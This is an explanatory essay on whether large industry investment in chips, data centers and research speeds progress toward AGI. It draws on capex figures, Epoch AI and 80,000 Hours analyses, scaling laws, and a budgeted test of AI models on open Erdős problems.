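# How large industry investment in AI could accelerate progress toward artificial general intelligence

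## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one and are spending on AI at an unprecedented rate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, based on the companies' own forecasts. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly chips, data centers and power supply. Many AI developers and forecasters believe that spending on this scale brings AGI sooner.

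### The premises

The argument for that belief has four premises:

1. Investment buys computing power and research.
2. More computing power and more research raise the capability of AI systems.
3. If present methods are not enough for AGI, the researchers and computing power that money pays for will produce the missing ones.
4. Competition makes each company go faster than it would alone.

The conclusion is that AGI arrives sooner than it would have with less money.

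Much of this reasoning appears in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay that the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. It traces AI progress to growth in computing power and in the research workforce. As long as both keep rising, the essay concludes, "we should expect researchers to keep finding new drivers" of progress. In its main example, from 2024, gains from larger training runs seemed to be slowing, but progress sped up after developers turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train models to reason through problems in steps. By 80,000 Hours' count, advances of this size come every one or two years, but one as fundamental as deep learning comes only every ten years or so. If AGI needs another advance that fundamental, there are very few past cases to judge by, and all of them predate the present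 level of spending.

Economic incentives are another reason to expect money to produce missing methods. If researchers agreed that AGI required solving only one more problem, the company that solved it could expect a far higher return than an ordinary investment offers. Investors would then have reason to fund researchers in every field that might help, from mathematics to neurobiology and philosophy, even if most of the work produced nothing useful. This argument holds only if people can recognize the problem and there are enough capable researchers to hire.

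For investment to speed progress, money has to buy computing power or research, and these have to raise capability. If either step failed completely, extra money would make no difference. Complete failure is unlikely, because companies short of chips could still spend money on researchers, and better methods could still help models that no longer improved with size. Partial failure is more realistic. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it.

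The argument needs its premise about missing methods only if larger versions of present systems would not reach AGI. In that case, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise, because if it were false, more money would only bring companies to the limit of present methods sooner.

Competition increases an effect that depends on the other premises. Without competition, AGI would still come earlier, though by less. If the supply of chips and researchers is fixed, competition doesn't speed up progress, because companies bidding for them raise prices without increasing the total amount of work.

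### What counts as AGI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calls AGI "a weakly defined term" in *Three Observations* (2025). He means by it a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. 80,000 Hours sets the bar higher, at almost all cognitive tasks and better than humans. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight definitions. (Language models drafted most of the text of their study, which the research organization RAND published, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

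Some of the eight definitions of AGI refer to jobs. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to "most economically valuable work". Others compare AI with a person, who may be a typical practitioner or the best expert in the field. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a theory of human cognition from psychology to test models in ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, with a serious weakness in long-term memory. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

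A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a stated step toward it, will arrive, and it can shift by decades depending on the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labor it was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably also do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, which is a reason to distrust any single date.

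The definition of AGI also affects how much money can help. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. 80,000 Hours considers the strongest argument against early AGI to be that long, ill-defined projects can't be checked quickly in this way. Extra spending might therefore bring forward by years a system that meets a narrow definition, but do much less for one that has to match people at everything.

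"Arrival" is ambiguous too. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects the economy. The argument about investment concerns the first of these. The later stages can take much longer. For example, American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector.

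### Compute, methods and time horizons

People in the field call computing power "compute" and classify it by use. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Research compute is used for experiments that test ideas before a developer commits a large training run to them. Inference compute is what a trained model uses to answer a question or carry out a task.

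More inference compute can also increase capability. When OpenAI let its reasoning model o1 work 100 times longer than normal on coding problems, the model's accuracy kept rising. 80,000 Hours estimates, very roughly, that a user who pays 100,000 times the normal price for a single question could get an answer of a quality that would otherwise be two years away.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power yield a more capable model. Effective compute combines the two:

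effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year. Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Effective compute has therefore grown about twelvefold a year. The two factors are linked, because researchers need compute to test new methods, although the formula makes them look independent.

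Because none of these quantities measures what a model can do, many forecasters use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to models. At a 50 percent success rate, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people a few seconds, and GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a few minutes. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours, which is beyond the range of METR's original tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, the horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. At an 80 percent success rate, however, the horizon is still only two or three hours. A long horizon in programming also does not show that a model can run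 a project that has unclear goals and involves other people.

### Who invests

Hyperscalers are companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They spend the most, but they build for customers and their own products as well as for research, so their capital expenditure is far more than what they spend on pursuing AGI. Frontier developers train the most capable general models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, which is also a hyperscaler. Neolabs are new research companies, usually founded by well-known researchers, that raise large sums before they have a product.

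More total investment may support some premises of the argument more than others. A hyperscaler's new data center adds to the supply of compute, but it does little for research into new methods if the company fills it with paying users. A neolab with a small fraction of that money may spend nearly all of it on such research.

### What "accelerate" means

Investment accelerates AGI if progress toward it is faster than it would have been had companies spent less. Fast progress alone does not prove this, because some of that progress would have happened anyway.

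According to 80,000 Hours' breakdown of the growth in training compute, spending grew 2.5-fold a year, chips became about 1.3 times as powerful each year, and better adaptation of chips to AI contributed another factor of 1.3. Multiplied together, these give growth of roughly 4.2-fold a year. If spending had stayed flat and chips had improved at the same rate, compute would have grown roughly 1.7-fold a year.

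A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes about 2.7 years if spending grows at its actual rate and methods improve threefold a year. If spending stays flat, it takes about 4.3 years with the same improvement in methods, and about 13 years if methods stop improving. Growth in spending could therefore save anywhere from a year and a half to more than ten years, depending on how much algorithmic progress itself comes from spending.

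The idea of calculating such a saving is old. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a future in which machines as capable as human scientists already exist and money can multiply them. He wrote *c* for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community equal to 1. *R* is the rate of spending on the machines and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Two equations connect them:

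dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

According to the first equation, the community grows by the amount spent times what each dollar buys. According to the second, a larger community makes computing power cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

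Because growth increases with the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite after a finite time that depends on spending. When *R* = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

| Rate of spending (R) | Years to the "infinity point" |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.51 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 |
| 1 | 4.62 |

The first tenfold increase in spending saves about ten years, and the next saves about six and a half, so each additional year saved costs more than the last. The equations eventually predict infinite growth. Solomonoff took this as a sign that they break down near that point, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold instead.

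A more serious limit is that the model covers only the progress made after researchers have a general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff thought finding that theory might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, and he offered no equation in which money shortens that time. He even thought the commercial success of AI was lengthening it, because industrial work drew good graduate students away from theory.

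### Speed, sufficiency and evidence

"Money speeds progress" is a claim about cause and effect, and it could be true even if AGI were a century away. People often confuse it with two other claims in public debate.

In one version of the argument, money is enough to reach AGI. Altman comes close to this view when he writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". On this scale, going from $1 billion to $10 billion gives the same gain as going from $10 billion to $100 billion. Steady progress therefore requires multiplying spending by the same factor in each period, unless computing power gets cheaper. Altman sees no reason for this growth to stop soon, since he expects the economic value of each step to rise even faster than its cost. He also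 has a financial interest in this view, because he runs a company that depends on investors who share it. Even if his formula is right, it does not show that money is enough, because companies could run out of chips, power or funds first, or the gains could leave out some ability that AGI needs.

A person can accept that money speeds progress and still deny that it is enough. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a prominent critic of language models, argues that these models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. He has proposed a different design, and his position is consistent with money speeding up work on it.

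The other claim is that high investment is evidence that AGI is near, because companies would not commit such sums without good grounds. This could be true even if the money had no effect on when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as an implicit forecast, but they warn that a company may spend simply because it fears that a rival will build AGI first. Forecasters also risk counting investment twice. If they extrapolate the growth of compute, they have already included the spending as a cause of progress, so investors' confidence adds evidence only if investors know something that the trend doesn't reflect.

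## How investment becomes computing power

To turn its AI budget into computing power, a company orders chips, builds or leases a data center, and secures electricity. It then uses the machines itself or rents them to others. Listed companies publicly report their spending every quarter, but it is much harder to find out how much of the resulting compute reaches a frontier developer, and how soon.

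### What companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count of the results they published in October. This was 84 percent more than a year earlier and 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, hyperscalers have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year. At that rate, the four companies' spending would be about $425 billion for 2025 and a little over $720 billion for 2026, which agrees with their own forecasts for 2026.

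| Company | Spent in the third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | January forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | October forecast for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Total | 210 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The figures include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate.

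Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have said they will spend considerably more in 2027 but haven't given totals. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies together will probably reach $1 trillion. Other forecasts cover different groups of companies. The rating agency Moody's expects the five largest American hyperscalers and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The bank UBS expects AI spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises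 AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. If UBS is right, growth will fall from 40 percent in 2027 to about 7 percent in 2028.

Some of this growth comes from higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of TrendForce's forecast to more expensive components, which raise the average price of an AI server rack. Spending is therefore growing faster than the amount of equipment it buys.

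Capital expenditure figures also leave out some projects. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion. Fitzgerald reports that it will pay a fifth of the cost and then lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029, so other investors bear most of the cost during construction. Companies have also promised money that they have not yet spent. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had not begun. Together these are more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, and *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they run past 2031.

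### From an order to a running chip

In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent went to data centers. According to a company statement quoted by Fitzgerald, the equipment generally has a useful life of six years, and the buildings last seven to 40 years. A company that wants to keep its computing power therefore has to replace the equipment, which is the larger part of the investment, within a decade.

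Much of the equipment money goes to makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Nvidia, the largest seller, took in about $60 billion from hyperscalers in its third fiscal quarter, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on the investor site Aktiencheck. That is more than 25% of the four companies' capital expenditure over a largely overlapping three-month period.

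A recent purchase by SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, shows roughly what AI chips cost. In October 2026 Musk confirmed that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing for GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*, the company had earlier estimated that this sum could buy roughly 360,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs in 5,000 racks. That is $8 million per rack, or about $111,000 per GPU including its share of the rack. Musk has not confirmed the model or number of GPUs, but he expects them in the first half of 2027, so SpaceX may wait up to eight months for delivery.

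Companies then have to install the chips in a data center. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI. These times apply to data centers that are already built and have power. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned in October 2026 that construction delays and financing problems could leave AI computing capacity idle in 2027, and Musk agreed.

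Finally, AI developers use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and part of a second site will cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

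Even a hyperscaler may have to rent computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related hardware, starting in October 2026. That is roughly $8,400 per GPU each month, so 13 months of rent would cover the price of a new Rubin GPU, though the rented chips may be a different model. Such high rents are a sign of scarcity. By May 2026, the hourly price of GPU time had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

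When OpenAI pays a cloud company for compute, it is renting chips that the cloud company has already bought. Adding OpenAI's compute budget to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure therefore counts the same chips twice.

### Who uses the computing power

Epoch AI compares developers that use different chips by converting their computing power into the equivalent number of H100s, a GPU Nvidia introduced in 2022. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six.

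| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | The company's own figures for data center power |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | One known campus with 500,000, and an OpenAI memo that estimates Anthropic's power capacity |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Two data centers with about 550,000, and some smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statements about how it divides its compute |
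| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI | Meta owned 2.3 million, and used about half for recommending posts and advertisements |

Epoch AI concludes that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of working AI compute, and the laboratories at Google and Meta had roughly another 15 percent. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might account for up to another 5 percent.

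It calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. The figures for Google and Meta are the weakest, because outsiders can't see how they divide their chips between AI research and other business. But the two companies together owned only about a third of the world's AI compute. Even if their laboratories had used all of that share, about a third of the world total would still have gone elsewhere, including to smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and systems for recommendations, image generation, biology and robotics.

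Much of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure never reaches a frontier developer. Google, for example, gives about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, whose customers can use it for any purpose. Frontier developers also have to use some of their compute to serve their users.

OpenAI's share has been rising quickly. Its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, its computing power grew even faster, about fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100 equivalents to 400,000 and then 1.7 million. By comparison, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Internally, OpenAI forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit"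 gigawatts in 2027. If this means 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2025.

### How long developers can outgrow the industry

A developer can grow faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of the industry's output. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two companies that together hold 20 percent of the world's compute. The two quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, so their share grows by a third each year:

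share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

| Years | Combined share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 41% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 5.6 | 100% |

Epoch AI estimates that the actual share of OpenAI and Anthropic was 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025, close to the example's starting point. If all five of the largest developers grew at this rate from a combined share of 45 percent, they would be using all the available compute in under three years. In practice they would reach the limit sooner, because long-term contracts already commit much of the remaining compute to other customers. Developers would have to outbid those customers or buy them out.

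Once the developers' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. The growth of the world's compute depends on how much companies spend and how much compute a dollar buys. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. For new compute to quadruple every year, spending would therefore have to grow by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1. If companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, they would have to spend about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029, which is nearly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI believes such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

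Even the recent tripling of the world's compute would be hard to sustain. If spending kept growing by 70 percent a year and compute per dollar by 30 percent, purchases of compute would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year (1.7 × 1.3). With the 7 percent spending growth that UBS expects in 2028, the factor would be only about 1.4.

AI progress would continue even if compute grew more slowly. If a developer buys the same amount of compute every year, its total still grows until it starts to retire old chips. It can also keep improving its methods and training new models with the compute it has. But if growth in compute is a main cause of progress, as the argument about investment assumes, progress would probably slow too.

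### Lead times

Lead time is the delay between deciding to invest and having the result in use. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how it grows with the size of the investment. The sums in the table are what a single developer invests in compute. The $300 billion figure is therefore the scale at which existing chip factories could no longer supply the developer, not the price of a factory.

| What the investment requires | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time | Example or detail |
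|---|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none | Google Cloud takes reservations a few hours or days ahead |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Meta needed six months to add 10,000 GPUs |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Often necessary for hundreds of thousands of GPUs |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Crusoe planned two years for a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas |
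| Upgrading chip factories | $30 billion | 2 years | New manufacturing equipment takes 12–18 months to arrive |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | TSMC's plant in Arizona needs about three years for construction alone |

Between $30 million and $300 billion, the lead time grows from almost nothing to four or five years, or about one year for each of the four tenfold increases.

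Longer lead times slow growth because investors want to see results before they commit more. Epoch AI expects them to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each step before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer to produce returns. An economic model called GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch AI considers this result dubious, and real investors are more cautious. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

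Epoch AI's forecast starts from OpenAI's stock of compute in 2025, which was worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. Longer lead times move the date to about 2035. The shift is this large because the delays accumulate, with each round of investment starting later than it otherwise would. A single one-year delay for each tenfold increase in the stock would add less than two years, since growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two such increases. The estimate of a year per tenfold increase is uncertain, and Epoch AI thinks it could be as low as four months.

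Companies can build data centers faster than usual. xAI finished Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one or two years. It is less clear that companies can save as much time on chip factories or power plants. SpaceX now has a much harder target. It aims to expand its data center capacity from 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026 to up to 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to UDN's *SpaceX財報／AI需求熱絡！年化營收衝千億美元 明年容量喊擴11倍*. To reach 20 gigawatts, it would have to add almost ten times the capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, in 15 months.

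A developer can also avoid most of the wait by renting compute that already exists, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. By Epoch AI's estimates, building a data center of that size would normally have taken Anthropic at least a year. Renting works only while other companies have compute they can rent out, so lead times will matter more to the largest developers as their share of the world's compute rises.

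Spending has also grown faster than the 2025 analysis predicted. Epoch AI expected the growth of developers' compute to slow soon, but OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026, and in October 2026 TrendForce raised its forecast of the industry's growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent. Some investors have also committed more money without waiting to see returns, including Alphabet, which has obligations of more than $1 trillion. The prediction of an early slowdown therefore looks wrong. However, the longest delays apply to a developer that invests hundreds of billions of dollars in compute, and OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 is well below that. Epoch AI also expected developers to keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two after their compute growth slowed, by giving those runs a larger share of their compute.

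### Power, memory and permits

Late deliveries led Microsoft to lower its spending forecast, which shows that money can be available before computing capacity is. The company planned to spend about $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*. The late capacity was GPU time it had arranged to rent from other companies, and it now expects to receive some of this in the first half of 2027. Weak demand does not explain the shortfall, since revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48 percent. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* suggests that electricity shortages and local opposition to data centers may cause such delays, though it does not establish this for Microsoft's suppliers. The effect is small so far, as the cut was about 3 percent of Microsoft's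 forecast for 2026.

Memory chips could be a tighter limit. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and customers have reserved almost all of the supply for 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz. A company that raises more money in 2027 can outbid another customer for this memory, but it can't quickly increase the total supply. If memory factories take as long to expand as the processor factories that Epoch AI studied, new investment would take about two years to increase supply through upgrades, and four or five through new plants.

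Getting electricity can take even longer. Moody's found that connecting a data center to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Several American projects therefore plan to generate their own power. But large power plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build, and turbine manufacturers wait 12 to 18 months for blades and vanes. SpaceX casts some turbine parts itself to shorten the wait, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk dispara los ingresos de SpaceX a 14.600 millones de dólares* (2026). Few other companies have the foundry skills to do this.

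Permits depend on governments and local residents. Environmental reviews under American federal law took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though in 2025 Epoch AI expected them to cause less delay under the current administration. Companies can also apply before they have raised the money, which shortens the wait once they have it. But Key4biz interprets the American midterm elections of 2026 as a demand for stricter regulation of data centers and more local say over new projects. If legislators respond, permits could take longer to obtain just as companies try to build more.

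## How computing power becomes capability

Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Researchers know most about the gains from training compute, because they have fitted formulas to the results of many training runs.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Its simplest form for training compute is

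L = a × C^(−b)

Here *L* is the error, *C* is training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from training runs of different sizes. The error measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. For a single word it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and *L* is the average over many words.

If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

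| Training compute | Error | Years if compute grows 4.2-fold a year | Years if spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 79% | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 4.8 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 9.6 | 26 |

The last two columns use 80,000 Hours' growth rates for training compute and do not account for improvements in methods. Even with better chips, cutting the error by 11 percent every year and a half requires spending to grow exponentially, as Altman's logarithmic formula also implies.

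Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published laws of this kind in 2020, with an exponent for compute close to 0.05. Some of their trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Gopher had 280 billion. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute because they trained it on more than four times as much text. Their formula also includes a constant for the error that extra compute can't remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

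With these formulas, companies could estimate what a larger training run would achieve before they paid for it. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges, though simple versions sometimes break down.

### From lower error to higher scores

If ten times the compute lowers a model's error from 2.0 to 1.78, the probability it typically gives to the right word rises from about 14 percent to 17 percent. Nobody could tell from this improvement whether the model can now repair a program or prove a theorem.

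Developers therefore also measure models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(K − D)))

*K* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is a slope that differs between benchmarks. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a steady rise at that rate could produce scores of 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 percent in successive years. A sudden jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up, and a score near zero is weak evidence that scores will stay low.

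Capability on this scale rose linearly while compute grew exponentially, which fits the idea that steady gains need ever larger budgets. But the same progress is exponential when measured by METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that an extra 0.55 units on this scale corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear or exponential growth in capability, or something in between.

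### Reinforcement learning and inference

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model's answers through post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models once used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training.

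That changed around September 2024, when researchers developed new ways to train reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because developers had been spending so little on post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods let a developer that spends $2 million on post-training cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and still reach the same performance. The saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

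OpenAI probably used this opportunity for GPT-5. Each full generation of GPT had previously taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks, such as programming and search. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI's projected spending on compute for experiments and training together rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These figures are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, OpenAI spent less on the final training run and more on the experiments that led to it.

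Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not have applied the new post-training methods to a larger model in time, because tests on large models take longer and use more compute, and good training problems were scarce. Developers also could not keep getting gains for so little extra compute. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total cost. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

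By then, training compute had become a poor guide to which model was best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Some models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform them. This is evidence against the view that the largest training run produces the best model. It fits better with the argument that well-funded companies will find more productive ways to spend their money.

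A company can also spend money on inference compute, paying extra now for an answer that will be cheaper later. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Paying extra helps only with tasks that today's models can complete at some price.

### Paying for solutions to open problems

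Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a test of how well AI models can solve open math problems on a fixed budget. The test consists of 68 conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest from 652 that were still open. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

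A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, and it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (disproved) | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
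| 74 (disproved) | Coloring of certain infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 (proved) | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 (proved) | Branching patterns inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | Networks that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repetition helps when a model succeeds only sometimes. If each attempt has a one in three chance of success, three independent attempts give a 70 percent chance of at least one solution. Repetition achieves little when the chance is close to zero. Astra made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five at each, and solved none.

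In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on the $300 budget and the 3 percent success rate. Across all attempts, the cost was at least $44,000 per problem solved. They conclude that "spending more finds more", but their results don't show how much more, partly because of a pricing error. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The failed attempts actually cost $545–572 each. Astra also solved problem 1 in the same run, but for $405, which was over the $300 budget, so they excluded that solution from the score.

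At the true prices, the run cost about $37,000 and solved three problems. Spending roughly six times as much brought the total to five. This comparison is doubtful because the extra attempts had different budgets and setups, and some of the money went to solving the same problems again. The spending reported to Astra during the run was also only about half the real amount, which may have affected how it paced its work.

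Requiring a formal proof also makes the test harder. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its written proof was 18 pages. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite. Astra may therefore have found some correct arguments that it could not formalize within the budget.

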